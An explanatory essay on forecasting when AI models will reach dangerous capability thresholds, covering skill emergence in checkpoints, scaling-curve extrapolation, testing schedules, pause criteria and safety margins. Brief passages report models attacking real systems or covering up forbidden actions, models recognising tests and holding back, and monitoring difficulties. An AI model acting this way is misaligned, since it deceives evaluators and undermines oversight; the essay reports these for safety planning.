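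The team tested four skills, each with a single prompt. The model had to finish copying a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or predict which of two named people a sentence would mention next. The team counted a model as having a skill if it gave the right next token the highest probability.

For every run that ended with the skill, Baherwani and colleagues then searched for the step at which it appeared. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, moved to the earlier or later half depending on the result, and kept halving. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method works only if a model keeps the skill once it has learned it, which they confirmed.

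All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to copy the string. Some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, although the training step at which they learned varied considerably between seeds. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

To find the cause, the team compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it. They gave both the same prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern in the later checkpoint. They then reran the earlier checkpoint with one head's pattern replaced by its later version, without changing any weights, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. After repeating this for each head, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect all at once.

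The earlier checkpoint could then do the task. The borrowed patterns closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and borrowing them for fewer heads closed less of it. For the copying task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the place to copy from, much like the two heads in an induction circuit.

This is good evidence about cause, because the researchers changed only the attention patterns. The earlier checkpoint could already use the right information when it had it, but could not find it in the text. The experiment does not explain why the patterns formed at that step and not 20,000 steps later. It also cannot be used as a forecast, because the patterns come from a checkpoint that already has the skill, and copying them brought the skill forward by only one checkpoint.

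Using one prompt per skill also makes the jump look sharper than it would on a benchmark, where the score is averaged over many prompts and would probably rise more gradually. When Baherwani and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter models on several copying prompts, the models learned to answer them at different training steps. On average, the important heads for two prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, but in one seed they overlapped only 1.4 times as much.

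Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so the team used artificial tasks to study what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one, the network saw a row of cells and had to predict the next row, where each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the old one. With 512 cells in a row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right three cells, it began to improve after about 100 steps. The network easily learned the task with short rows, where the rule was equally simple, so it was the length of the context that made the task hard.

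More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. If this is also true of large language models, a planned model with a longer context or a different number of heads could gain a skill earlier or later than a ladder suggests, even with the same compute. This is still a guess, because all the Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters and the skills were elementary. Planning a cyberattack presumably depends on many circuits, and nobody has shown that a single missing pattern delays such a skill.

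### How ignorance of the network's structure weakens a forecast

A fitted curve describes how a score has changed so far. Extending it assumes that the process that produced the score will keep working the same way, but different processes can produce the same scores up to the largest ladder model and then diverge.

Suppose, as an invented example, that small models solve problems by recalling similar ones. This works for 4% of problems at 10²⁰ operations and for three percentage points more with each tenfold increase in compute. In a second scenario, the models are also developing a general procedure for the problems that recall can't solve. The odds that this procedure works are 1 to 100,000 at 10²⁰ operations and rise tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute.

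| Training compute | Score with recall alone | Score with recall and a growing procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 10²¹ | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 10²² | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 10²³ | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| 10²⁴ | 16.0% | 23.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 19.0% | 59.5% |

A forecaster whose ladder ends at 10²² operations can't tell the two apart. Even on a 1,000-problem test, chance alone moves a 10% score by about one point, ten times the difference in that row. A straight line fits both columns almost perfectly, so the error bars would be narrow and the forecast for 10²⁵ operations would be close to 19% either way. The error bars account for noise in the scores and uncertainty about the line's slope, but not for the possibility of a second process.

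Real networks do switch processes in this way. In the grokking experiment, a memorising solution and a general one coexisted for thousands of passes. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a less noticeable switch in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Early in training, heads in the first layer contributed directly to the answers. The network kept improving at the task as its second layer formed induction heads, and by the end, removing the first layer's direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, from 99.99%.

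The problem is worse for a threshold than for loss, because a threshold may concern a skill that no earlier model has had. In that case, there are no past examples of how the skill's curve continues.

Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, makes a related argument about rare behaviour. A model that passes all 10,000 tests it is given could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes detecting structure as training adds it to the network, then using that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, without needing any examples of failure. Winer presents this as a hope, and the plan depends on methods that researchers are still developing.

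### The case for forecasting from behaviour alone

Defenders of purely behavioural forecasts can argue from their record that a forecaster doesn't need to know the network's circuits. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss, and its scores on most of a set of programming problems, without any account of its circuits. Observational scaling laws predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the benchmark scores of weaker models. Olsson and colleagues compare scaling laws to thermodynamics, which relates the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas without following individual particles.

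Behavioural methods can also help estimate the risk of rare failures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes work by Jones and colleagues (2025), who estimated how likely each query in a small sample was to bring out a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate risks, such as a model helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, to as many as 1,000 times more queries. This method answers part of Winer's worry, but only for a model that already exists.

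Another weakness of the argument from ignorance is that no prediction follows from it alone. It is a reason to widen the interval around a forecast, but it gives no basis for deciding how much, or whether the skill is more likely to come early or late. Understanding the mechanism might not narrow the interval either. Nanda and colleagues understood their network about as well as anyone has understood one, but could not predict when its performance would jump.

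The comparison with thermodynamics partly supports both sides. Someone who measured the volume of ice between −20 and −5 °C could fit a very good line through the points, but the line would not show that ice melts at 0 °C. Physicists can predict melting without tracking molecules because they have seen ice melt before. Similarly, behavioural forecasts are strongest for averages, for modest extrapolations within one model family, and for jumps that comparable models have already made. OpenAI's programming forecast fits this pattern, since it left out the problems that the small models couldn't solve.

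The argument from ignorance is strongest when that experience is missing because no model has shown the skill, the gap in compute is large, or the architecture is new. Forecasters lack that experience for many of the skills that thresholds describe. In these cases, they should treat the fitted interval as the narrowest they could justify, and widen it to allow for an unseen jump.

### Whether internal measures can warn in advance

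An internal measure gives a warning only if it changes before the score does. Some evidence suggests this can happen in language models as well as in artificial tasks. Barez and colleagues mention that circuits for recalling facts form before a model knows the facts, and that attention to sentence structure appears before grammatical skills improve.

However, they conclude that nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished network, identify the mechanism, design a measure for it and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. By then they know which skill appeared, when it appeared and which heads it uses, none of which a developer watching for a new dangerous skill would know.

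Howe's internal signal is a partial exception. Howe fixed the warning rule before training the new models, but the models were tiny, and Howe knew beforehand which skill to look for.

One way around the problem is to find the mechanism in a model that already has the skill and look for it in the next model. This works only if both models solve the task in the same way. Olsson and colleagues found evidence that GPT-2 has a second kind of induction head, which uses the positions of tokens and which their own models could not form. A detector that searched the weights for the usual circuit could miss it. Their definition of an induction head avoids this difficulty because it depends only on what the head does with a repeated sequence of random tokens, not on its weights. A warning measure based on behavior in this way is more likely to work on a new architecture.

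Some researchers hope to avoid choosing a mechanism at all. The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. Take a network whose loss is at a local minimum, and consider all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is higher by no more than a small amount ε. The volume V of this region shrinks as ε shrinks, roughly as

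V ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single parameter w, if the extra loss is w², the width of the region is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. If the extra loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller narrows the first region by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, which the theory treats as a sign of a simpler solution.

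Two networks with the same loss can have very different coefficients, so a change in the coefficient during training might indicate a reorganisation that does not show up in the loss. Researchers estimate the coefficient by moving the weights at random around their current values and recording how much the loss rises. Barez and colleagues report that in transformers the estimates change at points that match known stages in the formation of internal structure. Researchers made this match after training, and nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict such a stage before it happens. The coefficient is also a single number for the whole network, so a developer could not tell from even a reliable change which skill was about to appear.

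For now, an internal measure is most useful for deciding when to test. A developer can test checkpoints more often if the measure starts to change, but should still run the planned tests if it doesn't, because the skill may be forming through a circuit that the measure doesn't cover.

A complete explanation of a large model would remove much of this uncertainty, but leading laboratories no longer put that goal first. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately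 or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with current models than with forecasting. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text alone. Some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but tools that translate internal activity into text have made better progress. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They can help explain what an existing model is doing, but that is not enough to forecast what a larger one will be able to do.

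## Measuring the model while it trains

An internal measure can suggest when to test a checkpoint of the large model. The advantage over forecasting from a ladder of smaller models is that the checkpoint already has the planned architecture, data and seed. But its training is unfinished, so it usually scores lower than the final model will.

### Why checkpoints score too low

Part of the shortfall comes from the learning rate, which is still high in the middle of a run. A checkpoint from pre-training is also a base model, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Testers who have one day with a checkpoint will also do less elicitation than people who use the finished model for months. All of this lowers the checkpoint's score, so a developer should normally read the score as a lower bound.

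A forecaster can't correct for missing post-training by adding a fixed number of points to a checkpoint's scores. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Some skills may therefore be stronger in a checkpoint than in the finished model.

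On hard tasks, early checkpoints may all score near zero, which leaves no trend to extend. Patel and colleagues use proxy metrics that measure how well a model predicts the steps of an expert's solution, and these start to change earlier in training. They fitted power laws to the metrics over the first 350,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's pre-training, then extended them to about four times as much compute. The average error was 3% of the range the metric covered during training. This result comes from a single model, and a forecaster still has to convert the metric into a task score.

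### Getting a fairer score from a copy

The developer can correct for most of these problems on a copy of the checkpoint while the main run continues unchanged. The first step is to finish the learning-rate decay by training the copy a little longer while lowering its learning rate to near zero. If this takes 10% of the compute spent so far, doing it at a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the planned compute would add less than 10% to the run's total compute.

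The forecaster can compare the decayed copy's loss with the loss that the ladder's formula predicts for the number of tokens seen so far. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model with 70 billion parameters should have a loss of 2.02 after 350 billion tokens and 1.97 after 1.4 trillion. A decayed copy with a loss of 2.02 a quarter of the way through is on course, even though the undecayed checkpoint would seem to be behind.

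Next, the developer fine-tunes the copy, or trains it briefly on examples of the task. This teaches it the answer format and brings out skills that a prompt alone may miss. The developer then gives the copy the tools a real user would have and many tries at each problem. Cheng and colleagues tested a Qwen base model on a reasoning task called BoxNet. It solved 3.8% of problems on one try and 34.0% within 1,024 tries.

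Their reinforcement learning raised these figures to 9.9% and 51.0%. More often, especially in mathematics, it raised the one-try score but lowered the score with 1,024 tries. If an attacker could check many attempts, the developer should test the copy before and after any reinforcement learning.

Comparing the score with the forecast made before the run makes sense only after this. The ladder models need the same decay, fine-tuning, tools and number of tries as the model being tested. Otherwise, the comparison won't separate the effect of a stronger model from that of a better test.

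### Fine-tuning as a leading indicator

Fine-tuning can also reveal a skill before prompting does. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this effect to predict when a skill would appear in larger models. They tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. With few-shot prompting, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level. After fine-tuning, scores began to rise at a higher loss, so weaker models already showed the skill. With more fine-tuning examples, the rise began at a still higher loss.

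They described this with two formulas:

score = b + a × max(T − L, 0)

T = t + k × (log n)ᵐ

L is the pre-training loss and T is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The score stays at its floor, b, while L is above T, and climbs with slope a as L falls below T. The second formula gives T for a model fine-tuned on n examples, where t, k and m are fitted constants. The forecaster fine-tunes weak models on different amounts of data and fits both formulas together. Reducing n to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt then gives the loss at which a model should show the skill without fine-tuning.

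Snell and colleagues predicted the onset to within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks, using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. They then removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. They measured this lead as the training compute of the first model with the skill, divided by that of the best model needed for the prediction.

| Task | Lead in training compute |
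|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Predictions from weaker checkpoints than these failed. On GSM8K, one prediction between two successful ones also failed, probably because of noise. The margin for success was also generous, since a prediction could miss the loss by up to 0.1. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, lowering a loss of 2.13 by that much takes nearly nine times as much compute, so a prediction could count as a success even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than the lead it offered. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1.

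The team also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which all three Llama 2 models scored below 0.2%. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but the family had no larger model on which to check this.

A lead of two to four times is short for a forecast made before a run, but useful during one. If a fine-tuned copy shows a skill a quarter of the way through, the developer has the rest of the run to prepare. The method needs training examples of the task, which may be scarce or unsafe to collect for a dangerous skill. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents, whose tasks combine many skills. Some of the gain can also be trivial, since always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6% on GSM8K.

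### Forecasting the rest of a run from its beginning

A developer with several checkpoints can extrapolate the trend in the checkpoints' scores to the end of the run. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network to make this prediction using scores and token probabilities from only the first 20% of a run. The network's training data came from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

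The network predicts a range as well as a single score. Its 10–90% intervals, which should contain 80% of later scores, contained 77.6%, so they were slightly too narrow. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the usual sigmoid. About 90% of its advantage in accuracy over the sigmoid came from learning how past scores had developed, and about 10% from the token probabilities. Adding average loss to the past scores did not improve its predictions.

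Those intervals are reliable on average across 66 multiple-choice tasks. A developer can't assume they'll be as reliable for a single dangerous task, particularly one on which the model still scores zero.

In a wider test, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 682 real training runs and asked forecasters to predict each one from its first 20%. It scored the forecasts on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. On pre-training loss, the best curve-fitting program scored 0.66 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which also read the run's settings and code, scored 0.70. Their scores fell to 0.07 and 0.31 on runs that individual users had posted online, which were much harder to forecast because their measurements were sparse and noisy.

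The early part of a curve also doesn't reflect changes the developer will make later. The team trained 72 small models, with the final learning-rate decay and a code change both taking effect only after the first 20% of training. The run that was ahead at that point was no more likely than chance to finish ahead. When Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read a description of the code change, they correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in that change. A forecaster should therefore have the full training schedule, including planned changes to the data.

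Failures were harder to predict. When the team allowed false alarms on one in five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor flagged 41% of the runs that later failed.

### Reinforcement learning follows its own curve

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The training material therefore changes as the model improves, whereas the text used in pre-training is fixed in advance. The score also can't exceed 100%. For both reasons, a developer needs a separate curve for this stage.

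Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems kept out of training, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone. R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. (This A and B are unrelated to the constants in Chinchilla's formula.)

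The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the unsettled first 1,500, closely predicted the rest of the run. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 1.0. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

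These results apply to a training recipe the team had developed to be stable. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. Small details could also change the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final score.

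The extrapolation covered only a doubling of compute, and by then the curve was already flattening. A shorter run may give very little information about the ceiling, as these two made-up curves show. Both start at 20%, but one has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 80%, with B = 0.88 and C_mid = 21,400 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 80% |
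|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| 4,000 | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| 8,000 | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| 16,000 | 44.6% | 46.2% |
| 32,000 | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| 64,000 | 54.6% | 63.4% |

A developer who stopped fitting at 8,000 GPU-hours couldn't tell the curves apart. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead of estimating the ceiling. The line approximates the early part of the curve well but has no ceiling.

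Cheng and colleagues fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost identical over those 200 steps, with an average R² above 0.99. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as predicted by the sigmoid fit. Predictions were reliable for mathematics, which both models had trained on, but much less so for coding and planning tests. Developers often will not have trained a model for a dangerous skill, so predictions of that skill are likely to be less reliable.

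Here too, single tasks are noisier than averages. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks how the scores of AI agents rise over 12 hours of interaction with 134 task environments. A sigmoid fitted to the first 6.5 hours accurately predicted the average score for all five models tested, but the fit got steadily worse as the average covered fewer tasks. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that reward curves from a wide range of projects were hard to forecast. The best curve-fitting program in their main comparison scored 0.13, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43.

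Changing the measure can make performance easier to predict. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games. Average reward extrapolated poorly, but an Elo rating, based on which of two agents did better on the same game levels, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute and supported predictions for runs with up to 100 times more compute. But an Elo rating only ranks agents against one another, so a developer would still need to work out which rating corresponds to a threshold. The team also argues that scaling laws won't exist for every environment.

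A reinforcement learning curve measured on an early checkpoint would underestimate the finished model's scores. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and found that models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after a given amount of reinforcement learning. More pre-training data also made scores rise faster. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A developer should therefore run reinforcement learning on several checkpoints and extrapolate the trends in both the curve's starting level and its slope.

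### How often to test

Suppose a skill improves smoothly, with the odds of success rising ninefold for every tenfold increase in compute. Raising the score from 10% to 90% then takes a hundredfold increase in compute. The table shows how much the score can change between one test and the next.

| Score at the last test | Next test after a doubling | Next test after a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|
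| 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 20% | 33% | 48% |
| 40% | 56% | 71% |

Where the curve is steepest, the score can rise 16 points between tests if the developer tests at every doubling, and 32 points if it tests at every fourfold rise. A developer who wants to look closely before the score passes 50% would have to react at 34% on the first schedule and at 21% on the second. The curve can be steeper for reinforcement learning. With the exponent of 1.70 that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their largest run, one doubling around the midpoint covers 29% of the total gain, and a fourfold rise covers 53%.

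This calculation fails when a skill jumps. If a skill goes from 5% to 80% while compute grows by a fifth, the whole rise can fall between two tests, whether they come at every doubling of compute or every fourfold rise. The spacing then determines only how long the skill goes unnoticed. In a 100-day run that uses the same compute every day, tests at every doubling could fall on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100, and tests at every fourfold rise on days 6.25, 25 and 100. A jump on day 26 would go unnoticed for 24 days on the first schedule and 74 on the second. Even the first schedule has no tests between day 50 and the end of the run.

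Testing every week would limit the delay to seven days. But if each test included a decay that used 10% of the compute so far, 14 weekly tests would take nearly three quarters as much compute as the run itself. A better plan is to run quick automated tests on the raw checkpoint every week, and the full procedure at every doubling or whenever a quick test's score changes unexpectedly. The quick tests should include a continuous score, since it may change before the success rate does.

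### When to pause the run

Before the run starts, the developer should write down a forecast and its interval for each planned test, along with the results that would stop the run. The clearest reason to pause is a score above the forecast interval on a dangerous task. With 80% intervals, one result in ten should land above the interval by chance, so among ten independent tasks there is a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. The developer can avoid most false alarms by immediately testing the same checkpoint on fresh problems and pausing only if the score is still too high.

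A run should also pause if a fine-tuned copy can do a dangerous task much earlier than forecast, even if the prompted model still scores zero. The same applies if a continuous score improves faster than predicted at two tests in a row, or if the decayed copy's loss is below the forecast by more than the ladder's error on its largest models. In reinforcement learning, a score that passes the fitted ceiling by more than its margin means that the curve is wrong and can't be used to predict where the score will level off.

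After an unplanned change to the data, context length or reward, the developer should run a new full test before training continues, because the old forecast was made for a different run. A score far below the forecast doesn't require a safety pause, but the developer should check the answer format, tools and prompts before treating the low score as reassuring.

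## Setting a date and a safety margin for a dangerous capability

A test result can stop a training run only if someone has decided beforehand which score is too high. Forecasters also start by choosing a score at which a model counts as dangerous. They then estimate when models will reach it and check whether that leaves enough time to prepare safeguards.

### From words to a score

Companies write most of their thresholds in words. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons describes a model that can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Using the model, a team that had millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

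Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, because the test would be to make one. Suppose the threshold is "substantial help to a novice". A developer might break the novice's project into stages, pick those where advice matters most, and replace the dangerous agent with a harmless one that takes similar skills to make. The developer could then give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, and compare how far they get. Such trials are slow, so for routine testing the developer writes questions that a program can mark and chooses a warning score, such as the human expert average.

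Each of these steps loses information. Help is the difference between what a person can do with the model and without it, but a benchmark tests the model alone. A model could answer 90% of the questions and add little because the answers are all in textbooks, while another that answers 60% could help a great deal because it can work out why an experiment failed. The questions also leave out buying materials and hands-on work, and the word "substantial" doesn't specify where to set the warning score.

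AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, reported that participants in a meeting on how to define risk levels favoured stating them as expected harm where possible, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year attempt an attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. That would average one catastrophe per thousand years. A model that makes each attempt ten times likelier to succeed would raise the rate to one per century, which people can compare with other risks. But nobody has good data for converting a benchmark score into an estimate of how much likelier a model makes each attempt to succeed.

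Some thresholds include a number from the start. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which it defines as two years of normal progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. Normal progress here means the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. Both conditions require judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

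Other dangers never get a threshold because nobody knows how to measure them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI counts a capability as risk-relevant only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this covers only specific, named things that might go wrong. I think the objection holds for forecasting, because a forecaster can't extend a trend that nobody has measured.

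### Why benchmarks are better at ruling a danger out

An attack usually takes several skills, and a benchmark tests only some of them. A model can't provide the whole attack if it lacks a necessary skill, but it may have that skill and still lack others. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Before the test, the chance that the model is dangerous is 20%, and a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time.

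| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1% |
| 50% | 32% | 2% |
| 90% | 21% | 11% |

In the middle row, a model that fails the test is almost certainly not dangerous, but passing only raises the chance of danger from 20% to 32%. Passing a test that few harmless models pass would be much stronger evidence of danger, but such a test would have to cover most of the attack, so it would be slow to build and run.

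The bottom row describes a saturated benchmark, which almost every new model passes. A pass therefore provides almost no information, and a fail is so unusual that it may be due to a mistake in the testing. Saturation also ruins the forecast, because scores near the maximum stop rising even if the skill keeps improving. A developer in this position can build a harder test, run a trial with people, or assume that the model has crossed the threshold. A new test has no history, so the forecaster has to start a new trend or connect the two tests through a capability index.

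Ruling out a danger also depends on the model performing as well as it can. A capable model can fail a test because of poor elicitation, or because it recognises the test and holds back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Calculating the date

The basic calculation is a division:

months to threshold = 12 × gap / slope

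The gap is the threshold score minus the score of the best current model, in points on a benchmark or index. The slope is the number of points gained per year. With a gap of 10 points and a slope of 12 points a year, models should reach the threshold in 10 months.

The estimates of the gap and the rate of progress may both be wrong. If better elicitation would add three points to the current model's score, a measured gap of ten points is really seven. Progress may also speed up, as it did in Anthropic's capability index around Claude Mythos Preview.

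| Slope | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points a year | 10 months | 7 months |
| 24 points a year | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 48 points a year | 2.5 months | 1.8 months |

The forecaster next needs a margin for ordinary error, which should come from the record of earlier forecasts made in the same way over a similar period, not from the fitted line's error bars. Suppose there are nine earlier forecasts, and the worst underestimate was 4 points. If the new forecast is similar in kind to the old ones, each of the ten is equally likely to have the worst underestimate, so there is a one-in-ten chance that the new one will be too low by more than 4 points. The trend reaches the threshold in 10 months but comes within 4 points of it in 6, so the forecaster uses 6 months. With only four earlier forecasts, the chance of an underestimate worse than any before would be one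 in five.

The record of past errors mostly covers periods when the trend held, so a steeper trend and a jump need an allowance of their own. A simple way to add one is to give each possibility a probability. Suppose the slope has a 75% chance of staying the same, a 15% chance of doubling and a 5% chance of quadrupling. In the remaining 5% of cases, the skill jumps past the threshold in the next model, which is due in two months. If ordinary errors follow a bell curve with a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 4 points, the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is:

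| Months from now | Past errors only | Including a steeper slope or a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 11% |
| 6 | 10% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 62% |

A developer who accepts a 10% risk of being late would have six months to prepare according to the middle column, but slightly less than three according to the last. The three added possibilities affect the estimate more over shorter periods. Doubling all their probabilities raises the three-month figure from 11% to 21%. Because these probabilities are judgements, the forecaster should publish them separately from the fitted trend so that others can replace them.

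The calculation treats progress as continuous, but a company's models arrive one at a time. Suppose new models are due after 4, 8 and 12 months. If the trend reaches the threshold at 10 months, the third model will be the first to cross it. If the slope doubles, the trend reaches the threshold at 5 months, and the second model will be the first to cross. A developer with a planned training run can therefore replace the calendar trend with a forecast of that run's final score.

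### Setting the margin by the time safeguards take

A date is useful only in comparison with the time the developer needs. The developer can turn that time into an alert score, the score at which preparation has to begin:

alert score = threshold − slope × (preparation time + time between tests) − margin for past errors

The time between tests matters because a model can pass the alert score just after one test and go unnoticed until the next.

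Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an idea of how long preparation can take. On February 19, 2026, the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for ways around the filters. The target date was January 1, 2027, more than ten months later. Anthropic met the goal on October 6, after about seven and a half months. It had warned that progress on this research problem might be hard to predict, so the work could just as easily have run late. The goal also covered only one safeguard, and a new threshold may call for several.

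With seven and a half months of preparation, a test every two months, and the same slope and margin as before, the alert score is 13.5 points below the threshold. If the slope doubles, it is 23 points below. The developer in the example is only 10 points below the threshold, so it is already late in both cases.

An alert score can't protect against a sudden jump in capability, because the score may not move until the skill appears. To guard against a jump, a developer needs either safeguards that are ready before the run starts or the willingness to hold the finished model back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive announced such a hold at the end of November 2026. The company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Holding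 a model back from the public doesn't protect against theft, or against harm from the company's own use of it. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. Safeguards against those risks need to be ready by the day employees start using the model, or even the day training starts, rather than by the release date.

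A very wide margin also has drawbacks, because strict filters turn away legitimate researchers and tight security slows down a company's own staff. A sensible compromise is to begin slow, inexpensive preparation at an early alert score and delay the measures that burden users until a later one.

### What the companies' frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set out how often to evaluate models, and eight include conditions for halting development.

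Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

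The policy does require Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, including its plans for monitoring future risks. If Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days. With a slope of 12 points a year, models gain 3 to 6 points between regular reports. If the slope quadrupled, they would gain 12 to 24, so a 10-point gap could close between one report and the next.

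The threshold for automated research also allows Anthropic to act on a forecast alone, because it applies if the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain of that assessment. The statements are compatible because the earlier one assessed a single model, while the filing was about where research is heading. A threshold forecast should work this way, because a company that waits for a model to cross the threshold has no time left to prepare.

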